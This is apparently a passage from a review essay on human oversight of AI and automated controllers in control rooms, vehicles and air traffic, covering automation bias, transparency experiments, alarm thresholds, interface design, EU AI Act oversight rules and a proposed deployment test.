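Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50 per cent at zero. Someone who accepts 90 per cent of correct advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.28. If a new display raises these figures to 95 and 64 per cent, d′ is about 1.29, so the person has become more willing to accept advice but hardly any better at telling correct advice from wrong.

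*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) also measured how often people verified an aid's advice. A drop in checking could reveal overreliance before any error occurs.

Causes of overreliance include automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over other information, even when that information is right. Complacency means checking a system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. Either can lead an operator to carry out a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because no warning appeared. An explanation might reduce both by giving the operator something to check, but it might also increase them, because advice that comes with a reason looks more trustworthy.

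### A reason that exposed bad advice

Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, tested both possibilities in a doctoral thesis. Sixty people with an average age of 21 guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town. A software assistant called RoboLeader suggested changes of route. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and read messages from a commander. (Three other recruits fell asleep during their sessions, which says something about monitoring as a job.)

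Over three half-hour missions, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, six of which were wrong. It worked from incomplete information, and the participants sometimes had newer reports from the commander. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw RoboLeader's reason for each suggestion, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or six hours.

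| Display | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Correct suggestions rejected, out of 12 | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.6 seconds |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 7.5 seconds |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 8.1 seconds |

Showing participants RoboLeader's reason reduced wrong acceptances by about two-thirds and did not significantly change needless rejections or decision times. The reason probably helped because participants could compare it with what they knew. For example, if they saw that RoboLeader was avoiding a reported threat, they could notice that this conflicted with the commander's latest report that the area was clear.

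Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided. The decision times therefore measure how long people chose to take and don't establish whether they would have coped while the convoy kept moving.

Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. People in this group accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason. Wright had chosen the age as an example of information a designer might include that users wouldn't know how to use, and interprets the result as complacency caused by ambiguity. But these participants took no less time to decide, so they may have been confused rather than complacent. A person who doesn't know how far to trust a four-hour-old report may just accept the suggestion. In that case, they would need to know what the age implies, rather than the prompt to check that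 a complacent operator needs.

Higher trust again did not mean better error detection. People who saw the reason alone caught the most errors but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust score. Those who also saw the age of the information gave it the highest, and the difference in trust between the two groups was significant (p = 0.029).

In a second experiment with 60 people, Wright also gave participants information about the route RoboLeader was recommending. They now accepted an average of only 1.00 wrong suggestions without a reason, 0.90 with a reason, and 1.50 with a reason and its age. None of these differences was significant. An explanation seems to add little when people can check the advice directly. Wright says in the thesis that the ambiguous information encouraged complacency here too, but the increase from 0.90 to 1.50 could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

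The extra information about the route also led participants to reject more correct suggestions, between three and four of the 12, compared with about one in the earlier experiment. They caught more errors partly because they had become more inclined to reject suggestions in general.

### An explanation that people agreed with

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a less reassuring result from a larger sample of 131 students. The students had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of the vehicles and was correct 75 per cent of the time.

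For half of the missions, the screen showed only how the adviser weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered. If the adviser had overlooked a condition, that condition's symbol was missing from its chart. If it had miscalculated an effect, the screen showed the wrong number. Participants could therefore have used the explanation to find every error.

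With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct advice, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. Their d′ improved because they made fewer needless overrides, and they also became more inclined to agree with the adviser overall. The paper's title is accurate, but this explanation would not have helped a supervisor catch a controller's mistakes.

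The results may differ from those of Wright's first experiment because this explanation took more work to check. In that experiment, RoboLeader's reason could directly contradict a message the participant had already read. With the vehicle display, participants had to search for a missing symbol or a faulty number in a chart that otherwise looked complete. People who expect to find nothing wrong may not search very hard, and a tidy chart may reassure them. The two tasks were quite different, so this account is only plausible.

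### Does a confidence figure help?

A single number takes much less time to read than a chart. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tested whether displaying an aid's confidence would help people decide when to follow it (*When Transparency Fails*, 2022). They describe the same experiment more fully in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025).

Fifty-six psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions in an online task. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student had eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a manoeuvre. The aid was wrong in eight of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. Half the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

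Seeing the percentage made almost no difference to how often students followed the recommendations (75 per cent with it, 72 per cent without). When the advice was wrong, students who saw the percentage followed it 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who did not. Following wrong advice more often would be dangerous, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and a sample this size could have missed a real effect in either direction.

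The confidence figures may have been part of the problem:

| Difficulty of the scenario | Displayed confidence | Advice that was correct | Advice followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The displayed confidence varied by only 15 percentage points, while the aid's actual accuracy varied by 41. A student who saw 68 per cent in one scenario and 76 per cent in another might reasonably have treated them alike. Students also followed the aid less on harder problems whether or not they could see its confidence, so seeing it may have added little to what they already sensed. The experiment is better evidence against this display than against confidence displays in general, and Pharmer and colleagues cite earlier studies that found benefits, including some with drivers.

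Students who followed wrong recommendations passed the other ship at an average distance of more than 55 pixels, while those who rejected them passed at about 21. Wrong advice need not have been dangerous, because the researchers judged advice by efficiency and the rules of navigation as well as distance. Still, the difference is so large that it is hard to say what rejecting the advice achieved. The rates at which students followed the advice are easier to interpret.

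*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested confidence, with simpler labels. Participants learned that the adviser was 90 per cent confident when labelled "highly" confident and 60 per cent confident when labelled "somewhat" confident. When it was somewhat confident, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice. Overall, those who saw the labels did no better than those who did not.

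*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias if they saw an aid's current confidence. Some said they always rejected low-confidence advice, which worked because such advice was correct only 25 per cent of the time. If there are two options and low-confidence advice is correct 60 per cent of the time, rejecting all of it would produce the right answer in only 40 per cent of cases. A low figure is most useful when operators can tell from it what to do. A figure of 60 per cent mostly gives them reason to think again, which takes time.

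### Explaining before the event

An explanation given before the task doesn't use up any of the 180 seconds. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that the ship aid's advice was based on safety, efficiency and the navigation rules. The rules normally favour turning right to pass behind the other ship, so advice to turn left can look like a mistake.

Students followed 61 per cent of the correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study in which the aid did not consider the rules. They followed 68 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier study. Both differences would be improvements in judgement, and the result fits EASA's idea of latent explainability.

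The comparison is weak, though, because the researchers changed the aid's algorithm as well as the instructions, and they compared groups from separate studies. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the earlier rate for left turns as 63 per cent, which would mean that rate did not improve. In a proper test, everyone would get the same aid, but only half would have it explained to them.

### Why accuracy can rise while missed errors increase

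Meta-analyses disagree about the overall benefit of transparency. One by Sargent and colleagues, as summarised by Pharmer and colleagues, found that transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed, and increased people's dependence on automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average.

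Part of the difference may come from how often the advice was wrong. Take the invented person who used to accept 90 per cent of correct advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice, and now accepts 95 and 64 per cent:

| Share of advice that is correct | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 66% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 99% | 90% | 94% |

The person behaves the same way in every row. When the advice is very reliable, the person's greater willingness to agree raises accuracy to 94 per cent, even though they miss 64 per cent of the errors instead of 50. Average accuracy can therefore hide missed errors, the outcome that matters most in supervision, so experimenters need to report them separately.

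Studies also need to include errors like those a learned controller would make. In the three tasks described here, the researchers decided in advance when each aid would be wrong. A policy operating outside its training conditions may fail in ways that no experimenter thought to include, and its explanation may fail at the same time.

### Taking over a car

Driving researchers have measured the last part of an intervention in more detail than anyone else. A driver who takes over from an automated car has to work out again what is happening on the road and then steer or brake. An operator taking over a process faces a similar task. Most drivers are not trained operators, but they also have limited time to act.

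*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites measurements by Eriksson and Stanton, in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. A few drivers were much slower than the rest, so an average would be a poor basis for a safety margin.

In urgent cases, operators can have much less time to intervene. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator study at TU Delft in which drivers travelled at 100 kilometres an hour while doing a memory task. The car signalled them to take over when they were seven seconds, or about 195 metres, from a collision. If a written explanation took three seconds to read, the car would cover 83 metres in that time. After each takeover, the researchers asked drivers how much more or less time they would have liked,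 which directly measures whether the warning felt early enough.

A safe takeover depends on what the driver does as well as how quickly they respond. A driver might grab the wheel within two seconds and swerve into a lane without looking. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis* notes that mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well people take over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates reaction times from takeover quality, which it assesses with objective measures and drivers' own ratings. An explanation could easily slow the first response but improve the manoeuvre, and it would then look like a failure in a study that recorded only reaction time.

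Both simulator experiments varied the traffic and the task that distracted the driver, but neither varied the explanation. They show how little time a driver may have, but not whether an explanation would help. Other studies do examine explanations of takeover requests, and *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) cites one in which the explanations came after the event. Such explanations cannot speed up the takeover they describe, though they might prepare the driver for the next one. When a driver has at most seven seconds to take over, a symbol that marks the obstacle seems more promising than a sentence about the car's reasoning.

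There is even less evidence from control rooms. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how quickly operators overrule a faulty controller with and without an explanation. In the 2024 formaldehyde experiment, operators responded faster with AI suggestions, but the suggestions often arrived before the alarm. Displaying the reasoning of a ship's collision avoidance system slowed comprehension among the navigators who supervised it.

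### Directing the operator's gaze

If noticing the problem takes most of the time, showing operators where to look may help more than explaining anything. Patton, Wickens and colleagues, in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested an aid that highlighted which of six ships an algorithm rated most likely to be hostile. People often followed it, which made them faster and more accurate. The benefit depends on the aid usually being right, since highlighting the wrong ship draws attention away from the hostile one.

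Highlighting also loses its value if too much of the screen lights up. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to decide when a highlight is worth the interruption. Its simulated supervisor monitors 32 readings, eight for each of four delivery drones, such as battery level and whether the rotors work. The software tries to direct the supervisor's attention, which is unrelated to the attention weights inside a controller.

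Training with real people would have been slow and expensive, so Klößner and colleagues simulated the supervisor's gaze. Each step of the simulation works like this:

1. The simulator updates the drones' readings.
2. The software chooses which readings to highlight.
3. A gaze model, which the team had earlier adapted to monitoring displays, estimates how likely the supervisor is to look at each reading. The simulator picks one reading according to these probabilities.
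4. The supervisor's belief about that reading becomes correct. Beliefs about the other readings stay as they were and gradually go out of date.

The software learns to maximize

reward = −Σ weight × |actual reading − believed reading| − H × (number of highlights)

The weight reflects how important a reading is. Rotor function has a weight of 100 and distance to the target a weight of 1. The researchers set H, the penalty for each highlight, at 500.

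Suppose a rotor has failed, so its reading has changed from 1 to 0, but the supervisor still believes it works. The penalty is 100 points for every step the mistaken belief lasts, and 500 points for highlighting the rotor for one step. Highlighting is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the supervisor notice the failure more than five steps earlier. Like the designer of the 40-second explanation, the software has to make sure that an interruption will prevent more harm than it causes.

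In one example, a drone ran into dangerous wind while a failed rotor was recovering. The software highlighted the rotor. The simulated supervisor looked at the wind speed, then at the rotor, and the software removed the highlight. It did not highlight the wind speed because the supervisor had already seen it. Klößner and colleagues point out that a fixed rule, such as highlighting every critical reading for five seconds, might have drawn so much attention to the wind that the supervisor missed the rotor.

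The example also shows a weakness in the reward, which penalises an unnoticed recovery as heavily as an unnoticed failure. As a result, the software directed the supervisor to a recovery while the drone was in danger. The simulation also assumes that supervisors know a reading once they have looked at it, which Bainbridge's point about log-keeping gives reason to doubt.

Klößner and colleagues call their results preliminary. The software sometimes failed to highlight a critical reading when doing so would probably have helped, and its behaviour depended heavily on the gaze model and the penalty. They have not yet tested it with people. In real use, the software would have to estimate what the supervisor had seen, presumably with an eye tracker.

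For an AI controller, a similar system could highlight a reading that strongly affects the controller's action and that the operator has not checked recently. The highlight would both explain the action and prompt the operator to look at the reading, but the system would need to accurately measure how much each reading affects the action.

### Alarms before the controller fails

Marot and colleagues designed an agent for power grids that sends the operator an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its action. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe it as a way to keep the operator from falling out of the loop. Marot co-wrote that paper, so the description is not independent. The agent is also meant to explain its incorrect actions to build trust.

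An advance alarm gives the operator more time to think, rather than helping them think faster. An operator who knows ten minutes ahead that the agent may struggle with an overloaded line can study the grid before anything goes wrong. The alarm also signals when to pay attention, which is what someone supervising a steady stream of actions needs most.

The operator still has to choose what to do. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room, which gives evidence for and against a range of options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. They argue that this mitigates both overreliance and underreliance. It seems a sensible defence against automation bias, but comparing several options takes longer than approving one, so it would work best when the alarm comes early.

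Every alarm has a threshold, and moving it trades missed errors for false alarms. Because errors are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose a controller makes 2,000 decisions a month, of which 20 are errors that the operator ought to correct:

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| Errors missed | 2 | 6 |
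| False alarms among the 1,980 good decisions | 99 (5%) | 20 (1%) |
| Total alarms | 117 | 34 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 41% |

In general, if p is the share of decisions that are errors, h the share of errors that set off the alarm, and f the share of good decisions that do,

share of alarms that are real = h·p / [h·p + f·(1 − p)]

The sensitive alarm catches four more errors than the strict one but raises 79 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing an error does more than about 20 times as much harm as answering a false alarm, which is surely true if the error leads to a blackout. But this assumes that operators keep answering the alarms. If so many false alarms led them to ignore half of all alarms, they would correct only nine errors with the sensitive alarm, compared with 14 with a strict alarm that they always answered.

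Improving the controller makes the alarms less believable. If it made two errors a month instead of 20, fewer than 2 per cent of the sensitive alarms would be real. SPOT's INTERVENE label at the traffic junction would have the same problem in ordinary use.

An explanation could reduce the time operators spend on false alarms. If an operator needed two minutes to check each one, 99 false alarms a month would take more than three hours. An explanation that let the operator dismiss each one in 20 seconds would cut this to about half an hour. But a plausible, wrong explanation might lead the operator to dismiss a real alarm just as quickly.

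The same arithmetic applies to overrides in the experiments, where between a tenth and a third of the advice was wrong. If only one in 100 of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, and people behaved as they did when they saw its reasons, they would catch eight of the ten errors in 1,000 suggestions and needlessly reject about 91 correct ones. People would probably behave differently if errors were so rare, most likely by rejecting fewer suggestions and missing more errors.

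An alarm based on low confidence will also miss errors that the controller makes with high confidence, such as those caused by a stuck sensor. If half of the 20 errors were of this kind, the sensitive alarm would catch about nine errors instead of 18, with just as many false alarms. Making the alarm more sensitive would hardly help, because the controller's confidence would be about the same for these errors as for correct decisions. Catching them requires a separate check on the sensors, or an operator who notices that the controller's reasons do not match conditions in the plant.

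## How should explanations be built into a control room?

An operator who is running a process can't take in a faithful attribution, a good forecast and a sensible alternative all at once. A designer can show each one permanently, when the operator asks for it, when something conflicts, or after the event is over. The most direct evidence of what operators would choose comes from Fennedy and colleagues' interviews with air traffic controllers.

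### What air traffic controllers asked for

Fennedy and colleagues asked all eight controllers to imagine a busy sector at peak traffic, where the AI proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers went through 11 goals a controller might have in that situation and asked whether each would call for an explanation.

| Goal | Controllers who wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
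|---|---|
| Write a report | 8 |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Understand why similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Learn from the AI | 6 |
| Resolve a disagreement with the AI | 4 |
| Adjust the advice | 4 |
| Balance several objectives | 4 |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Follow advice they already agree with | 0, and 1 on request |

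Controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations when they were worried about safety or bias.

The table shows how many controllers wanted an explanation, not how much it mattered to them. When they ranked the goals from most to least important, safety had a median rank of 1.5, reports 9.25 and talking to supervisors 9.5. The differences between the rankings were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), which is unsurprising with eight people. Still, a designer who only counted requests would put the most effort into paperwork, which the controllers tended to rank last.

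Controllers who disagreed with the AI did not always want an explanation. One said they would mostly not need one after rejecting advice, while another said an explanation could completely change their decision. Both positions are reasonable, because reading the AI's reasons does little for a controller who has already decided and is short of time, but may greatly help one who suspects they have missed an aircraft.

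Five of the eight saw no use for explanations when they doubted the system, and one of them said that distrust would make any explanation suspect too. A plant that introduces a new controller should probably rely on training and a record of the controller's performance, rather than on explanations, to earn operators' confidence.

For live traffic, the air traffic controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would open a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar. They wanted to be able to switch explanations off, and one said that keywords would be enough. Another preferred to read or see explanations rather than hear them, because audio can be misheard. For reviewing an event afterwards, they wanted more detail, with pictures of the traffic, ideally while replaying the radar recording.

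### Why a "Why?" button is not enough

People press a "Why?" button when they have doubts. All eight human controllers said they would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven wanted no explanation in that case. But if a faulty gauge misleads both the AI controller and the operator, they will agree, and the operator will have no reason to press the button. Explanations on request can help an operator settle a doubt, but they do little to prevent overreliance.

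Some explanations therefore need to open by themselves, triggered by the state of the process and not by the operator's suspicion. For a plant, sensible triggers might be:

- two instruments that should agree no longer do
- the readings have moved outside the range of the controller's training data
- the controller's action differs from normal operating practice by more than a set amount
- the operator begins an override, at which point the screen shows the predicted result and whether the valve will hold its position

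Each trigger is an alarm, so designers face the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms as with any other alarm.

The display should always show who is in control, what the controller is doing, what is likely to happen, and how close each valve is to its limit. Showing how close the valves are to their limits helps reveal the camouflaged failures that Bainbridge warned about. When the controller does something unusual, a short reason should appear beside the action. People should be able to check that reason against other information, as in Wright's first experiment. An operator can check "Level low" by looking at another gauge, but "Optimising column performance" can't be checked this way.

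Adding more to a display can make it worse. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) describes a third display from what appears to be the same Toulouse experiment that Cartocci and colleagues reported. This "storyboard" showed the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do if action were delayed. Participants looked at each display for 30 to 60 seconds and rated it from 1 to 5.

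| Rating | Plain solution | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 4.11 | 3.56 | 2.78 |
| "I understand why", easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| "I understand why", hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Felt confident using it | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

The two explanations did not make people feel that they understood the reasons any better, and the fullest display was the hardest to learn. Almost all the averages are exact ninths, so they seem to come from nine people, and small differences mean little. They are also ratings, not tests of understanding. But the storyboard included useful material, such as the consequences of waiting, and its poor ratings may reflect the effort of taking it all in at once.

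An explanation used after an event can be much longer if the software saves the necessary data at the time. For each significant action, the log should hold the readings, the controller's memory if it has one, the forecast, the software version and what the operator could see. Engineers can then recompute attention weights or attributions for the controller that acted, even if a new version has since replaced it.

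The record should be separate from any report that the AI helps to write. Two of the controllers wanted the report to include their own point of view, without the AI fully controlling the writing. Two also liked the idea that an AI might word it in a way that protected them. But an investigator needs to know what happened, and an account written to protect someone could easily leave out important facts.

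### Ordering explanations by level of detail

Designers can arrange material like the storyboard's in layers, so that operators open only as much as they need. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* bases its layers on a psychological theory that people think of an event more abstractly the more distant it seems in time, space or social relation. The paper applies the theory to AI systems in cockpits, control towers and airport operations, using it to decide what information to present, when, for how long and in how much detail. It does not specify the visual design.

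Its worked case is an assistant for air traffic controllers at airports with a single runway. The assistant suggests an order for arrivals and departures and gives a text explanation for every change. Controllers can select parts of the display to see more detail. In an invented example, the layers might read:

1. "Flight B now lands before Flight A departs."
2. "Flight B is early, and Flight A is not ready."
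3. "Flight B arrives in 3 minutes. Flight A needs 4 minutes to reach the runway. Keeping the old order would delay both."

A controller who can see that Flight A is still at its stand can stop reading after the first line. One who thinks Flight A is ready may learn from the second line that the assistant has made a mistake or has newer information.

Sorting by abstraction can bury a specific fact that overturns the whole explanation. Suppose the assistant's information about Flight A is ten minutes old. Sorting by abstraction would put its age in the third layer, even though it could make the first line wrong. A better rule is to promote any fact that could change the decision, however technical. The designer also has to explain what the fact means, whereas RoboLeader's display showed ages without explanation. A message such as "Flight A's status may be out of date, check with ground control"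 explains the problem and gives the controller a way to respond.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

The number of layers an operator can use depends mainly on how much time they have. At about four words a second, a 20-word sentence takes five seconds to read. That is too long for a driver who has seven seconds to avoid a collision, but not for a plant operator who has ten minutes.

| Time available | Typical setting | During the event | Before or afterwards |
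|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Tower, vehicle | A symbol on the hazard and a clear sign of who is in control | Training on when the system fails, and replays |
| Minutes | Process plant, power grid | A short reason, a forecast and a deadline, with more on request | A review of unusual actions |
| Hours or more | Planning, training | Alternatives, trade-offs between goals, and readable rules | Comparison of plans with results |

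The same operator may move between these rows within one event. An air traffic controller can have several minutes before a conflict alert and very little time after it. One controller in Fennedy and colleagues' study wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before the alert. A grid operator may have time to weigh several options in the morning but only minutes to act on an overloaded line in the afternoon.

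When time is running out, the software could hide detail by closing only the optional layers and keeping each remaining item in a fixed place. If the items moved, the operator would have to search for them when time is shortest.

Training is the best place for explanations that take a long time to absorb. All eight air traffic controllers said that explanations were very important when they were learning the job. Their instructors paused the simulator to explain a complicated situation, or went over a recording afterwards. In live traffic, instructors talked while pointing at the radar screen, because written instructions would have taken too long. Instructors at a plant could teach operators about an AI controller in a similar way, by pausing a simulated fault and asking them to predict the AI's next action before explaining it.

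### What control rooms do now

Few researchers have designed explanations this carefully for control rooms. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) reviewed research on AI decision aids, with a particular interest in railways. They identified 43 relevant studies published since 2015 and examined 25 in depth. Of these, 20 dealt with situation awareness, 12 with trust and only seven with explainability. Four concerned electric power, four nuclear plants, two railways and one air traffic control.

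Only three studies covered all three topics. Two come from the group behind the formaldehyde experiment. In the third, a railway study, researchers used SHAP to show which factors mattered and interviewed users about the explanations. In other studies, researchers used influence diagrams, or programs whose logical rules could be turned into readable reasons. Attention weights are not among the methods the review describes.

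Eleven of the 25 studies used a user-centred approach to assess the system, and only three of those also used one to design it. Researchers often measured explainability with questionnaire items such as "How would you rate the level of explainability?", but the answers are weak evidence of whether anyone would catch a fault. The review covers only published research, so equipment suppliers may have done more work than it includes. But anyone at a plant who wants to copy an established design for explaining an AI controller will struggle to find one in this literature.

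### A screen for the distillation column

The distillation column from earlier, with invented figures, can serve as a worked example of one screen. The column's level gauge reads 4 per cent below target, the supply of waste heat is rising, and the AI controller is closing the steam valve from 60 to 40 per cent open over one minute. Operators usually take five minutes to make such a change.

| Item | What the operator sees | Method that supplies it | When it appears |
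|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "Steam valve 60% to 40% in 1 min. Operators usually take 5." | The controller's command and records of manual operation | Always |
| Signals | "Level low, waste heat rising" | Perturbation or SHAP scores, compared with normal running | When the action is unusual, with a full list on request |
| Predicted course | "Level back on target in 6 min (4–8)" | The policy run forward in a simulator, many times with different disturbances | Always |
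| Alternative | "Hold at 60%: level leaves its band in 10 min" | The simulator, with the alternative held in place | On request, or when an override begins |
| Limits | "Conditions unlike training" or "Level gauges disagree" | A comparison with the training data and a cross-check of sensors | When a limit is reached |

The three lines shown for this unusual action total about 25 words and take six or seven seconds to read. An operator who wants to know how much production the fast closure is expected to lose can open the alternative and see the reward bars, which show that loss beside the protection of the level.

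If the controller used attention over named sensors, its attention weights could supply the second row, but only after they had passed a faithfulness test on that controller. Weights that have not passed belong in the engineers' log. The predicted course also needs checking by comparing past forecasts with what the column did.

The row on limits should not come from the policy's own action probabilities, since those can be high when the controller is wrong. One alternative is to measure how far the present readings are from the training data:

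D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is their average in training, and Σ records how much each reading varied and how they varied together. D is called the Mahalanobis distance. With a single reading, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it can also detect unusual combinations. Suppose two readings normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One is now 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the other 1.5 below. Neither is remarkable alone, but together they give

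D² = (1.5² + 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5 + 1.5²) / (1 − 0.9²) = 45

so D is about 6.7, far outside normal conditions. An unfamiliar state is only a warning, since the controller may handle it well, and it may also fail in a familiar one.

Suppose the main level gauge is stuck at 4 per cent below target and the real level is normal. The controller will keep closing the valve because the reading never improves. The signals row will correctly show the controller responding to a low level. The forecast will look fine too, because the simulator starts from the same false reading. Two of the items most likely to reassure the operator would therefore fail to reveal the fault, even though both methods are working as intended.

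A second gauge makes the fault visible. The software can run the forecast twice, starting once from each gauge. If the second gauge is right, the continued closure will push the real level out of the top of its band in nine minutes. A correction takes three minutes to work and half a minute to enter, so the latest time to decide is

9 − 3 − 0.5 = 5.5 minutes from now.

The screen could then show "Level gauges disagree. If gauge 2 is right, act within 5 minutes." Five minutes is enough time to send someone to look at the column or to switch the valve to manual. The deadline serves a similar purpose to the delayed solution in Hurter and colleagues' storyboard, but takes only one line. If the column has only one level gauge, the software could estimate the level from the flows in and out. Without any independent information about the level, none of the methods on the screen would expose the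 fault.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act includes duties that bear directly on such a screen. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions covering the system's capabilities, limitations, accuracy and human oversight measures.

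Article 14 covers that oversight. Its text, as given in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires designers to include "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. A permanent warning about automation bias might satisfy a lenient reading of that last requirement without helping anyone catch an error.

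None of these duties binds high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I.

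Annex III covers safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A grid controller could therefore be covered, but a controller in an ordinary chemical plant is not clearly covered. The 2026 amendments narrow what counts as a safety component. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

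This line may be hard to draw for a controller that saves fuel in a district heating network. Its purpose is efficiency, but a bad action could overheat a boiler. If a separate safety system would always shut the boiler down in time, the owner might argue that the controller's failure would not endanger anyone. That argument is weaker if the plant relies on an operator to notice the problem, and the quality of the operator's screen then becomes part of the safety case.

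If a supplier put a controller into service before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers and regulators could well disagree about whether retraining the same network on new data counts as a significant design change.

The European Union has removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components.

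EASA has begun to fill in the aviation part with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes this as the first of two steps, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Until then, EASA's concept papers remain its fullest guidance on explanations for people operating a system.

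In a paper published by the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also holds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless the role is workable, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover. Nuclear and grid regulators do not seem to have published anything as specific about explanations for operators.

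None of these rules requires a particular method. A supplier may use attention weights, SHAP, a forecast, readable rules or some combination, as long as the operator can understand and oversee the system. This flexibility is sensible because results vary so much between controllers, but it means a supplier can't show that a screen is adequate by naming a well-known method. The supplier needs evidence from the specific controller and the people who will supervise it.

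### A test before deployment

Before involving operators, engineers should test whether the explanation is faithful to the controller, using input changes that imitate real sensor faults. They should also compare forecasts with recorded outcomes, especially during upsets. If the signals row fails the faithfulness check, no operator should see it, because a trial with operators might show only that they find it convincing.

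Trained operators then run the process in a full simulator, with ordinary alarms and other work to do. Each operator uses both the normal screen and the screen with explanations. An operator who has seen a stuck gauge on one screen will recognise it on the other, so each screen should have a different set of faults, and the two sets should be about equally hard. Half the group should get the first set with explanations, and the other half should get the second set with explanations.

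The faults should include stuck and drifting sensors, conditions outside the controller's training, and a deliberately bad policy, such as a copy saved early in training. There should also be long stretches with no fault. Because explanations can fail too, the experimenters should vary the controller and the explanation separately:

| | Explanation is correct | Explanation is misleading |
|---|---|---|
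| Controller acts well | Does the operator leave it alone? | Does the operator override it needlessly? |
| Controller acts badly | Does the operator catch the error? | Does the operator still catch it from other evidence? |

The bottom right cell matters most for overreliance, and a test in which every explanation is correct would leave it out.

For each fault, the experimenters record whether operators detected it, how long they took to respond and whether they corrected it before the deadline. They also count needless overrides. Average response time can mislead if it leaves out faults nobody noticed. Suppose that with explanations, operators catch all ten faults in an average of four minutes, but without them, they catch only the five easiest, in an average of three minutes. The normal screen looks faster even though operators using it missed five faults. The share of all faults corrected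 in time avoids this problem.

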